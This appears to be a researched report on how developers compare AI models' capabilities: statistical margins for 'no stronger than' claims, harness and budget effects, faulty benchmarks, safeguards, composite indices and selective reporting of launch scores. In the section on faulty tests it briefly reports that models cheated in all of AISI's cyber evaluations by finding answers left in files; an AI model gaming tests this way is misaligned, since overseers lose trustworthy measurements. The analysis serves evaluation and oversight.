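The new model scored lower, but the data are compatible with it being up to 6 points stronger. If the developer had set a margin of 3 points, it could not make its claim. To exclude a lead above 3 points, it would need a standard error of about 3 points, which takes about 515 tasks per model if the scores stay at 60% and 62%. But if those were the models' true success rates, a new test of that size would exclude such a lead only about half the time, because the measured gap would often be narrower than 2 points. For an 80% chance, the developer would need almost 1,200 tasks per model.

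Developers can get by with fewer tasks if they give both models the same ones and compare the results task by task. Some tasks are hard for every model and some are easy for every model. With separate samples, one model may simply draw an easier set. With paired tasks that cannot happen, and only the tasks on which exactly one model succeeds add uncertainty. If q is the share of such tasks, d is the difference between the scores and n is the number of tasks, the standard error becomes:

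√((q − d²) / n)

For the same scores of 60% and 62%, the benefit depends on how often the two models disagree.

| Tasks that exactly one model solves | Standard error with 200 tasks | Largest plausible lead | Tasks needed to exclude a lead above 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 points | 1.7 points | about 108 |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | about 216 |
| 30% | 3.9 points | 4.4 points | about 324 |
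| 48% (successes unrelated) | 4.9 points | 6.0 points | about 515 |

Singh found that a model and its compressed copy typically disagree on about 12% of questions, and that pairing cut the number of questions needed to roughly a quarter. Two models from rival companies will probably disagree more often, so pairing should save fewer questions. Pairing also requires the reference model's result on every task, which a developer can get by running that model but not from the single percentage in a rival's launch announcement.

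Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. A three-point difference could matter a great deal on a test of working cyberattacks but may mean nothing on a general knowledge test. The Frontier Model Forum considers modest gains acceptable when a model is far from a dangerous threshold, but warns that near the threshold a small gain may be real progress towards it. The margin should therefore shrink as the danger grows, but a smaller margin requires many more questions. Singh calculates that 962 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, are enough to show that a compressed copy is within 3 points of an equally good original, while 8,656 are needed to show that it is within 1 point. Developers sometimes begin with only part of a benchmark to save time, which makes a narrow margin even harder to meet.

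A generous margin makes the test easy to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, counted a model's scores in the two languages as equivalent if they were within 10 points. All 12 models tested this way passed, although four had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin is suitable for checking that the two sets of puzzles are about equally hard. With a 3-point margin, a model with a 4.8-point gap would have failed.

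A developer can avoid arguing about the margin by reporting the smallest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own processing, did this. In the example of the 200 separate tasks, the developer would state that it had ruled out a lead of more than 6 points. Regulators and critics could then decide whether that was good enough.

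A developer that claims dominance must pass this test on every relevant benchmark. It does not need a stricter significance level for each one, because a single failure defeats the claim. But a model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. A few large, well-chosen tests are therefore more useful than many small ones.

### Harness, effort and computing budget

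These calculations account only for chance and assume that the scores measure ability. A badly designed test can give a precise but wrong result no matter how many tasks it includes.

The harness is one of the largest sources of error, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Within each harness, ARC Prize also varied the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before it acts.

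| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting changed Astra's score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the other. More effort did not always help, and Astra did worse at low effort than with none. Astra could look much weaker or much stronger than a rival model with a published score of 50%, depending on which score in the table the developer used.

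OpenAI had explained such gaps a few weeks earlier, when its changes to the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra showed the same effect.

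Testing both models in the same harness is often fair for ranking them on a leaderboard, and ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness for this purpose. It uses its other harness to find out what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Someone who wants to misuse a model will choose whatever software works best with it, so a shared harness that happens to handicap the new model could make it look safely weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's Code as expecting developers to use the best available elicitation and to match what potential misusers could achieve, by adjusting the tools, prompts, scaffolding and computing budget or by training the model further. In a comparison, developers have to put this effort into both models. A developer that works hard to elicit the reference model's capabilities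 but spends little time on its own model will understate its own model's relative strength, even if unintentionally.

The computing budget can make scores misleading in a similar way. Testers usually limit the number of steps a model may take or tokens it may use. AISI explains that these limits had little effect on results until recently, because many models got stuck early and a larger budget rarely helped them. Newer models continue to make progress for longer. Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's simulated networks when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. In a later study of seven benchmarks, AISI found that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25% and that newer models gained the most, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents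 can actually do*.

A low time limit can make a new model appear only as capable as an older one that it would easily beat given more time. To rule this out, a tester can raise the limit until both models' scores stop rising, or report the scores at several time limits.

The scoring method can matter as much as the test itself. Singh took one model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the text, which raised the score from 23.2% to 56.6%. Two developers who report results on the same benchmark may have used different extraction rules.

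### Contaminated, faulty and saturated tests

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model saw the questions or answers during training. Contamination raises the model's score without making it better at similar tasks. If a benchmark is contaminated for the reference model but not for the new model, the new model looks weaker relative to the reference model than it is.

Faulty tasks can also make score comparisons misleading. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4%, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a faulty test that an equally able model fails.

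An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Two models each solve 80% of the 418 problems with no known fault, or about 334. The new model fails all 82 faulty problems, while the reference model has memorized the answers to half of them. The new model therefore scores 67% and the reference model 75%. The new model appears 8 points weaker and would easily pass a non-inferiority test, although the two models have the same ability.

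Faults that affect two models equally tend to hide differences between them rather than create them. If the answer key is wrong, a strong model and a weak one both lose the mark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. If neither model could score on any of the faulty problems, a 10-point lead on the sound ones would have shrunk to less than 6 points overall. Some of the errors were probably less damaging, but a developer using a fixed margin could have wrongly concluded from the faulty version that a stronger model was within that margin of a weaker one.

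Models can also score points by cheating, for example by finding the answer in a file that the tester forgot to remove. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the records of what each model did, because a success rate alone doesn't show whether the model broke into the target or cheated.

Like a shared fault, a ceiling on scores hides differences between models, which is why the hacking test Cybench barely separated Opus 4.7 from Mythos. OpenAI says that Astra has reached the limit of what FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench can measure. A later model that matched its scores on those tests might be equal to Astra or far ahead of it. Two models that both score zero on a very hard test may also differ greatly on easier ones.

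In December 2026, models reached the top score on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building and had expected to go unsolved for longer. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs, and that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results distinguish Sol from the two Astra models but don't show whether either Astra model is weaker than the other. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

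The cost of each run still shows a difference. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that looked only at success rates could have concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was no stronger than the model before it, even though an attacker with a fixed budget could have run it about two and a half times as often.

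The comparison with Mythos is less certain. Infosecurity Magazine concluded from the results that the Astra models were far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but AISI had tested Mythos in April on The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. The Astra models' success on a harder test suggests greater ability, but AISI would need to run all three models on the same test to measure the gap.

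### The bare model and the product

Customers usually use a product that combines a model with safeguards. The safeguards lower the product's score on dangerous tasks without removing the model's underlying ability.

Claude Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which can distort a comparison. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable returned to the market in July 2026, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. The underlying model had not necessarily changed. Suppose that it could solve 80% of a set of security tasks, that Opus 4.8 could solve 50%, and that the classifier sent 60% of requests to Opus. A test of the product would then give a score of 62% (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50), but anyone who found a way past the classifier would get 80%.

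Safety classifiers can lower a model's scores enough to change published rankings. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity and biology. They found that safety classifiers had lowered the overall scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and published a second ranking that left out the three fields where the classifiers sometimes intervene. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, but Kan and colleagues thought this was probably because its rivals refused more often. A developer that used this result to argue that its own model was no stronger than Neon in biology would be treating refusals as a lack of ability.

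Kan and colleagues consider either ranking defensible, since one shows what a customer gets and the other comes closer to what the model can do. A developer deciding on a release has to choose between them according to the risk. If it plans to publish the weights, or is worried about theft, successful jailbreaks or its own staff's use of the model, it needs to compare the bare models. If it wants to know what ordinary customers could do while the safeguards hold, it should compare the products, and then test separately how well each product's safeguards resist attack. It should not compare the new product with its safeguards on to a reference model with them off, since refusals alone would make the new model look weaker.

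AISI disabled the safeguards on the Astra models before testing them on Zero Energy. OpenAI says AISI did the same in an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the underlying model. The EU's Code also asks developers to give outside evaluators a version with the fewest safety mitigations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The public versions of Sol and both Astra models might all have scored at or near zero on Zero Energy, and a reader could have concluded that the models were equally harmless.

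The Zero Energy results do not measure what criminals can now do with Astra, because the network had no staff watching for intruders, AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections, and a configuration error let the models start with more access than AISI intended. However, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's view that the results show the models' minimum abilities, not their limits. The test's limitations matter more for judging absolute risk than for ranking the models. If Sol failed on the same simplified network, that is still good evidence that it was the weaker attacker.

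### Composite indices

Combining many benchmarks into one number might seem to solve the problem of choosing among them. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explained the method behind it. They assume that each model has a single level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as:

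score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Nobody can observe these abilities and difficulties directly, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these values to minimize the squared errors in its predictions of the known scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Only the differences between ability and difficulty affect the predictions, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

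On this scale, GPT-5 has an estimated ability of 2.65 and o3 has 2.51. The formula predicts scores of 93.4% and 92.5% on WinoGrande, less than a point apart. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.5, it predicts 53.7% and 50.2%, a gap of 3.5 points. The formula therefore accounts for ceiling effects, where an easy test produces a small gap in scores despite a larger gap in ability.

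The method can also compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models connect the two tests. It relies heavily on these connections because Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some scores came from Epoch's own consistent tests, but others came from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models, so many of the errors in the original scores carry over into the index.

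An index like this can support broad statements. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so a model a full unit behind the frontier is nearly two years behind, and its developer has good reason to expect it to be weaker at most things. But the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Ho and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each estimate by how far they could move it before the fit became 5% worse. This shows how sensitive the estimate is, but it is not a 95% bound, so a developer cannot use it directly in a non-inferiority test.

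The index also cannot show that one model is weaker than another in every skill, because it gives each model only one ability value. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that this is a simplification. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A model may score far above the prediction because it is specialised or because its developer trained it with that benchmark in mind. Either way, two models with the same index value can differ widely in a skill that matters for safety.

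A comparison within one field is narrower but more useful for a decision about one risk. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI added that this finding did not predict whether later open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer could cite the finding when estimating how much a hacking tool would add to what criminals already have, but not when assessing biological risks.

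### The minimum evidence for "no stronger than"

A developer that wants to rely on this claim needs at least the following:

1. **A specific claim.** It names the version of the reference model and the kind of harm, and specifies whether it is comparing bare models or products.
2. **Measures fixed in advance.** These include direct tests of the dangerous ability as well as general benchmarks.
3. **Equal and serious effort on both models.** The tester runs them on the same tasks, both in a shared harness and in the best harness known for each, with enough computing budget for the scores to level off. For a claim about bare models, the safeguards are off for both.
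4. **Sound tasks.** Someone has checked them for errors, contamination and cheating, and neither model scores close to zero or 100%.
5. **A margin fixed in advance.** On every relevant measure, the upper bound on the new model's lead is below it.
6. **Task-by-task results.** An outside evaluator can see them, even if the tasks are too dangerous to publish.

A developer can meet these conditions most easily when the reference model is its own, and can meet most of them for an open-weight model. Meeting them for a rival's closed model is much harder, because the developer can't switch off the rival's safeguards. If it tests its own model without safeguards against the rival's product, it will probably overstate how capable its model is relative to the rival's, which is at least an error on the side of caution. If it uses the rival's best published score, it will probably understate its model's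 relative capability, because the rival probably put more effort into that score than the developer put into testing its own model.

Outside evaluators are in a better position to compare models. AISI has tested models from several companies, some with their safeguards off, and in July 2026 it worked with the US government's CAISI to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with leading American closed models. AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the American models in cyber capability. But a developer that uses the EU's exemption for "similarly safe" models can skip independent evaluation, so it may be the only one to check the benchmark comparison that the exemption depends on.

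## How developers choose and report benchmark results

People outside a company who want to know how strong its model is usually start with the score table in the launch announcement. A table of correct numbers can still mislead, because the developer decides which tests and competitors to include, how to run the tests and how many times to run them. Selective reporting means making those choices so that the results support a conclusion, which at a launch is normally that the new model is the best available.

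### The choices behind a score table

The most obvious choice developers make is which benchmarks to include. If a new model and a competing model are equally able and take 20 independent tests, without ties, the new model has an 87% chance of winning at least eight. Its developer can therefore usually fill an eight-row table with wins and leave out the other results.

The choice of benchmarks can decide which leading model ranks first, because the models have different strengths, even though the benchmarks overlap. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. Astra also scores a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but on its software engineering index Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each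 publish an accurate table that ranks its own model first.

Outside testers face the same problem. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, changed the contents of its Intelligence Index twice in about a week after Astra's launch. The Turkish news report *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, from TRT Haber, gives the scores.

| Version of the index | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Fable's lead |
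|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 | 2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |

Artificial Analysis had changed its index, while both models had stayed the same. It had dropped a science test that the best models had saturated, added new tests and increased the share of questions it keeps secret from 20% to 45%. These changes are sensible, but a company quoting the index could still pick the version that suited it.

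Readers are less likely to notice a test that a developer leaves out. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical commentary, pointed out that OpenAI's launch materials for Astra didn't include GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. At the launch, OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era", and OpenAI's charter defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) by the ability to do most economically valuable work. The omission is odd, since OpenAI could have run its own test at any time. But it doesn't show that Astra did badly, and OpenAI published some unflattering results. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* reports that in the launch tables, Astra came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

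Developers also choose which competitors to include and where to get their scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards rather than testing the models itself. But a rival may have no published score. When OpenAI announced Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5 had no published result on that test, as Willison noted, so readers could not compare Astra's score with that of its closest competitor.

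Besides the harness, the developer chooses how much reasoning effort the model may use. OpenAI says in a disclaimer on its launch post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". A pre-launch draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at the maximum effort setting. The published figure of 99.9% was the best result at any setting. The choice made little difference in the more favourable harness, but it would matter far more in the Standard harness, where Astra's score varied widely with effort.

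The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task scores 30% if it gets one try. If it gets five tries and any success counts, it scores 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Both measures are legitimate, and the second may better indicate what a patient attacker could do, but comparing one model's five-try score with another's single-try score is misleading.

A table without a cost column omits another difference between models. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points, Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, TRT Haber reported. OpenAI has good reason to publish that comparison, but less reason to publish one between Astra and its own previous model, Sol. Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol at maximum effort, according to TNW, although the two models had the same score on the version of the index in use at launch.

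Presentation can mislead even when the numbers are right. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart of scores on a programming benchmark, with 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o. PC Gamer criticized the chart in *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* because the heights of the bars did not match the numbers. The mismatch was probably a careless mistake, and anyone who read the numbers could spot it.

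### Publishing the best of several results

A developer that tries several versions of a model and publishes the best score will exaggerate, even if it measures every version honestly. Suppose it tests ten variants that are all equally good, and chance moves each measured score away from the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points. Some scores come out too high and others too low, and the developer publishes the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of n scores will on average exceed the true value by:

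E(n) × 2 points

Here E(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten variants, E(n) is about 1.54, so the published score is on average 3.1 points too high.

| Variants tested | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |

If a developer reports the best of ten scores, and a rival with an equally good model tests it once, the developer will report the higher score 91% of the time. Each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest, and ten of them belong to the developer.

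A rival that compared its own new model with the published score could therefore overlook a lead of about 3 points.

Testing variants is reasonable when they really differ, because the developer may find a better model. If the variants' true abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score will average 4.4 points above the true ability of a typical variant, with half of that gap coming from real improvement and half from luck.

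The same calculation applies if the developer runs one model ten times or tries ten different prompts. The exaggeration is smaller if all the variants answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises every score without affecting which variant wins. The developer can remove the exaggeration by choosing the winner in one round, testing it again on new questions and publishing only the second score.

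### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, ranks the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes, analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that LMArena had let a few developers test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before it released its open-weight Llama 4 series in April 2025.

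If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, the best score would on average have been two standard deviations too high. The variants presumably differed in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them was real.

The researchers also found that large companies got more data from the Arena, which they could use to train models to do better on it. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. In the researchers' experiments, training on Arena data improved a model's results on questions like those on the Arena by up to 112% in relative terms, though this doesn't mean that the model became twice as good in general.

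LMArena replied that the study contained errors and that its policy was fair because every developer was free to submit more models. It also said that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. Cohere had an interest in the outcome because its own models were on the leaderboard. But LMArena did not address the statistical problem in its reply. A ranking can still favour the developers that submit most often, even if all of them are free to do so.

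Meta's launch of Llama 4 showed how a private variant could mislead readers. Meta announced an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model, enough for second place. The score came from what Meta called an experimental chat version, which differed from the model people could download. LMArena later ranked the downloadable version 32nd. Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them, as Forlini recounts.

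LMArena said Meta had not acted as it expected developers to, and updated its rules to require fair and reproducible evaluations. The change addressed the difference between the tested model and the released one. LMArena still allowed private testing and continued to defend it.

### OpenAI's changes to the Astra table

OpenAI revised its launch table for Astra several times within about a day. It published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, compared copies saved by an internet archive and found that five metrics had changed by 5.20 p.m. Some had changed again by the following evening.

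| Measure | Model | First version | After republication | Next day, if different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | OpenAI considering a return to 5.5% |
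| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | |
| HealthBench Professional | Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | |
| Coding | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | |

The table only partly supports TNW's conclusion that the changes mostly favoured Astra. Eight scores changed after the first version. Four of the changes improved Astra's position, and the other four improved a competitor's or Sol's. The largest change helped Astra, whose lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath grew from 9.8 points to 19.6 before settling at 14.6.

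OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the scaffold and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. It first blamed the temporary withdrawal of the post on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and finally on an unrelated problem that it could not disclose.

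Chance could explain the changes on FrontierMath. All the percentages fit a test of 41 problems, which would mean Fable 5.1 solved 36 problems, then 32, then 34. With so few problems, a score near 83% has a standard error of about 6 points, so two runs could easily differ by several points.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the hallucination rates. Both models' rates fell by between 2 and 3 points and then returned to exactly their original values. OpenAI may have switched between two versions of the test or two sets of settings. Chance alone would produce a change as large as Astra's about one time in five if the test had 200 questions, but less than once in 200 times if it had 1,000. OpenAI did not give the number of questions in Astra's system card, according to Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, whom Forlini interviewed.

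OpenAI was considering going back to 5.5% as Sol's ExploitBench score because, it said, the 11.5% score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. The lower figure describes the product more accurately and also makes Astra's improvement look larger.

Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They said that a company could do this very quickly and that it helped with marketing. The archived pages don't show how many times OpenAI ran each test, so they aren't enough to confirm or rule out benchmaxxing. They show that another company looking up Fable 5.1's mathematics score for a comparison could have found 87.8%, 78% or 83%, depending on the hour it checked.

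Astra's results were more modest in independent tests. TNW reported that Astra scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, level with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 and behind Fable 5.1 at 70. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. On OpenAI's own test, it fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. A customer who saw only OpenAI's test might therefore expect Astra to make things up far less often than a customer who saw only Artificial Analysis's.

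### What the public record leaves out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of how people report benchmark results, gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. It then matched the different names that sources use for the same model or test, so that readers can trace a claim to its origin. For example, a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" is Artificial Analysis's result on MATH-500, one version of that benchmark.

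The collection covers 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a result, either the developer or an outside tester. Readers can therefore rarely check one measurement against another. The share of results that came only from developers was 15.1% for agentic benchmarks (in which a model carries out a task over many steps), 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

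Where several parties had tested the same model on the same benchmark, their scores differed by more than 5% in only 7.2% of cases. But in a narrower set of 181 comparisons between organisations, 94 (52%) differed by more than 5%. Some disagreement is inevitable, because two honest measurements that each have a standard deviation of 2 points will differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time. That would explain the 7.2% but not the 52%, which probably reflects differences in how the organisations ran the tests.

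Finding the cause of a disagreement is hard because the settings are usually missing. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with the basic information needed to repeat the test, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of results. No agentic benchmark result came with the test plan or the limits on the model's run, although the harness and budget can matter most on these tests. On 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none.

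These figures cover only what reached the researchers' database. The researchers' software may have missed settings that a developer gave in a footnote or in the text of a system card. The figures therefore show that settings are hard to find and compare, but not that developers kept them secret.

System cards should contain more detail, because outsiders rely on them to judge a company's safety claims. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in three system cards against STREAM, a reporting checklist that McCaslin had helped to write. The cards, all from spring 2025, were OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two people assessed each test independently, and all three authors settled any disagreements. They then invited the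 companies to comment.

On the test that each company's card described best, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable checklist criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company met the criterion in full or in part. No company gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation or a concrete description of a result that would have changed its conclusion.

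The omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts took one test in a harder format than Gemini did, so that comparison isn't exact, but the results look much more serious with the experts' scores included.

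The o3 card shows how an easy format can hide progress. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to solve problems in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI used a version in which models pick one correct answer from several choices, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models its recommended format, in which they had to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

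A reader who relied on the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at a skill relevant to biological weapons. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier format to give that impression, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the card came out. But wrongly concluding that a new model is no stronger than an old one has the same effect on a release decision whether or not anyone intended the error.

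Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed cards available and excluded companies that had published little or nothing. Their findings therefore probably make the industry's reporting in spring 2025 look better than it was. The findings also predate STREAM's publication, so they can't show whether developers have since followed it.

### A statistical test for gaming

Ho and colleagues, who devised the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, looked in a large collection of scores for signs that developers train their models for particular benchmarks or publish only flattering results. They reasoned that these practices would make models seem more capable on benchmarks that developers advertise than on benchmarks they ignore. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had ever publicly reported a score on it.

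The ignored benchmarks tended to be newer and harder. To make the two groups comparable, Ho and colleagues kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. That left nine in the optimized-for group, and they chose the ten ignored benchmarks with results for the most models. They estimated each model's ability twice, once from each group. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they needed one benchmark in both groups, so they repeated the calculation with each benchmark in that role and averaged the results.

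Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks into two random groups, 100 times for each shared benchmark, and measured the gap each time. On average, random groups produced a gap as large as the real one about 22% of the time (p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on the shared benchmark). By the usual standard of 5%, the study found no significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report scores strategically.

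But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The measured gap was also more than half the spread among the ten best models. If one company's scores were inflated by 0.12 units and its rivals' were not, the company could move up several places in the ranking.

The design could also hide gaming in several ways:

- **One report counts for everyone.** If Meta alone had published a score on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues treated it as optimized-for when they assessed every other company's models too.
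- **The result is an average over all models.** One company could have inflated its scores heavily without moving the average much.
- **Many scores came from outsiders.** If a developer published the luckiest of ten runs but Epoch tested the model again, the exaggeration would not appear in the data.
- **Training can spread.** A developer that trained on tasks resembling popular benchmarks might also raise its scores on ignored benchmarks of the same type, which would shrink the gap.

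Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employed two of its five authors. The code is public, so others can repeat the analysis with newer data. Doing so would be worthwhile because the study appeared in 2025 and doesn't cover any of the disputed tables of 2026.

### Innocent explanations

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch. The checkpoint, the time and computing power allowed, the harness and the grading method are usually still changing. At OpenAI, separate research teams also calculate different metrics and send them to a central team, which makes it easy to report an outdated number by mistake.

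A launch post with every known benchmark would be unreadable, so a company has to choose, and it will naturally include the tests on which its new features were meant to raise scores. A missing competitor's score may mean only that nobody has run the test yet. Tests also take time and can cost tens of thousands of dollars, as ARC Prize's did for Astra, so a developer may not want to pay to run them on several competitors' models.

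One way to distinguish honest mistakes from selection is to check whether errors over many launches mostly favor the developer. Random errors should help the developer about as often as they hurt it, while selection should mostly help. If outsiders remeasured 20 advertised scores, chance alone would make 17 or more come out lower only about once in 800 times. The Astra revisions are too few for such a test. They also came from OpenAI itself, so they exclude any exaggeration that OpenAI left in place.

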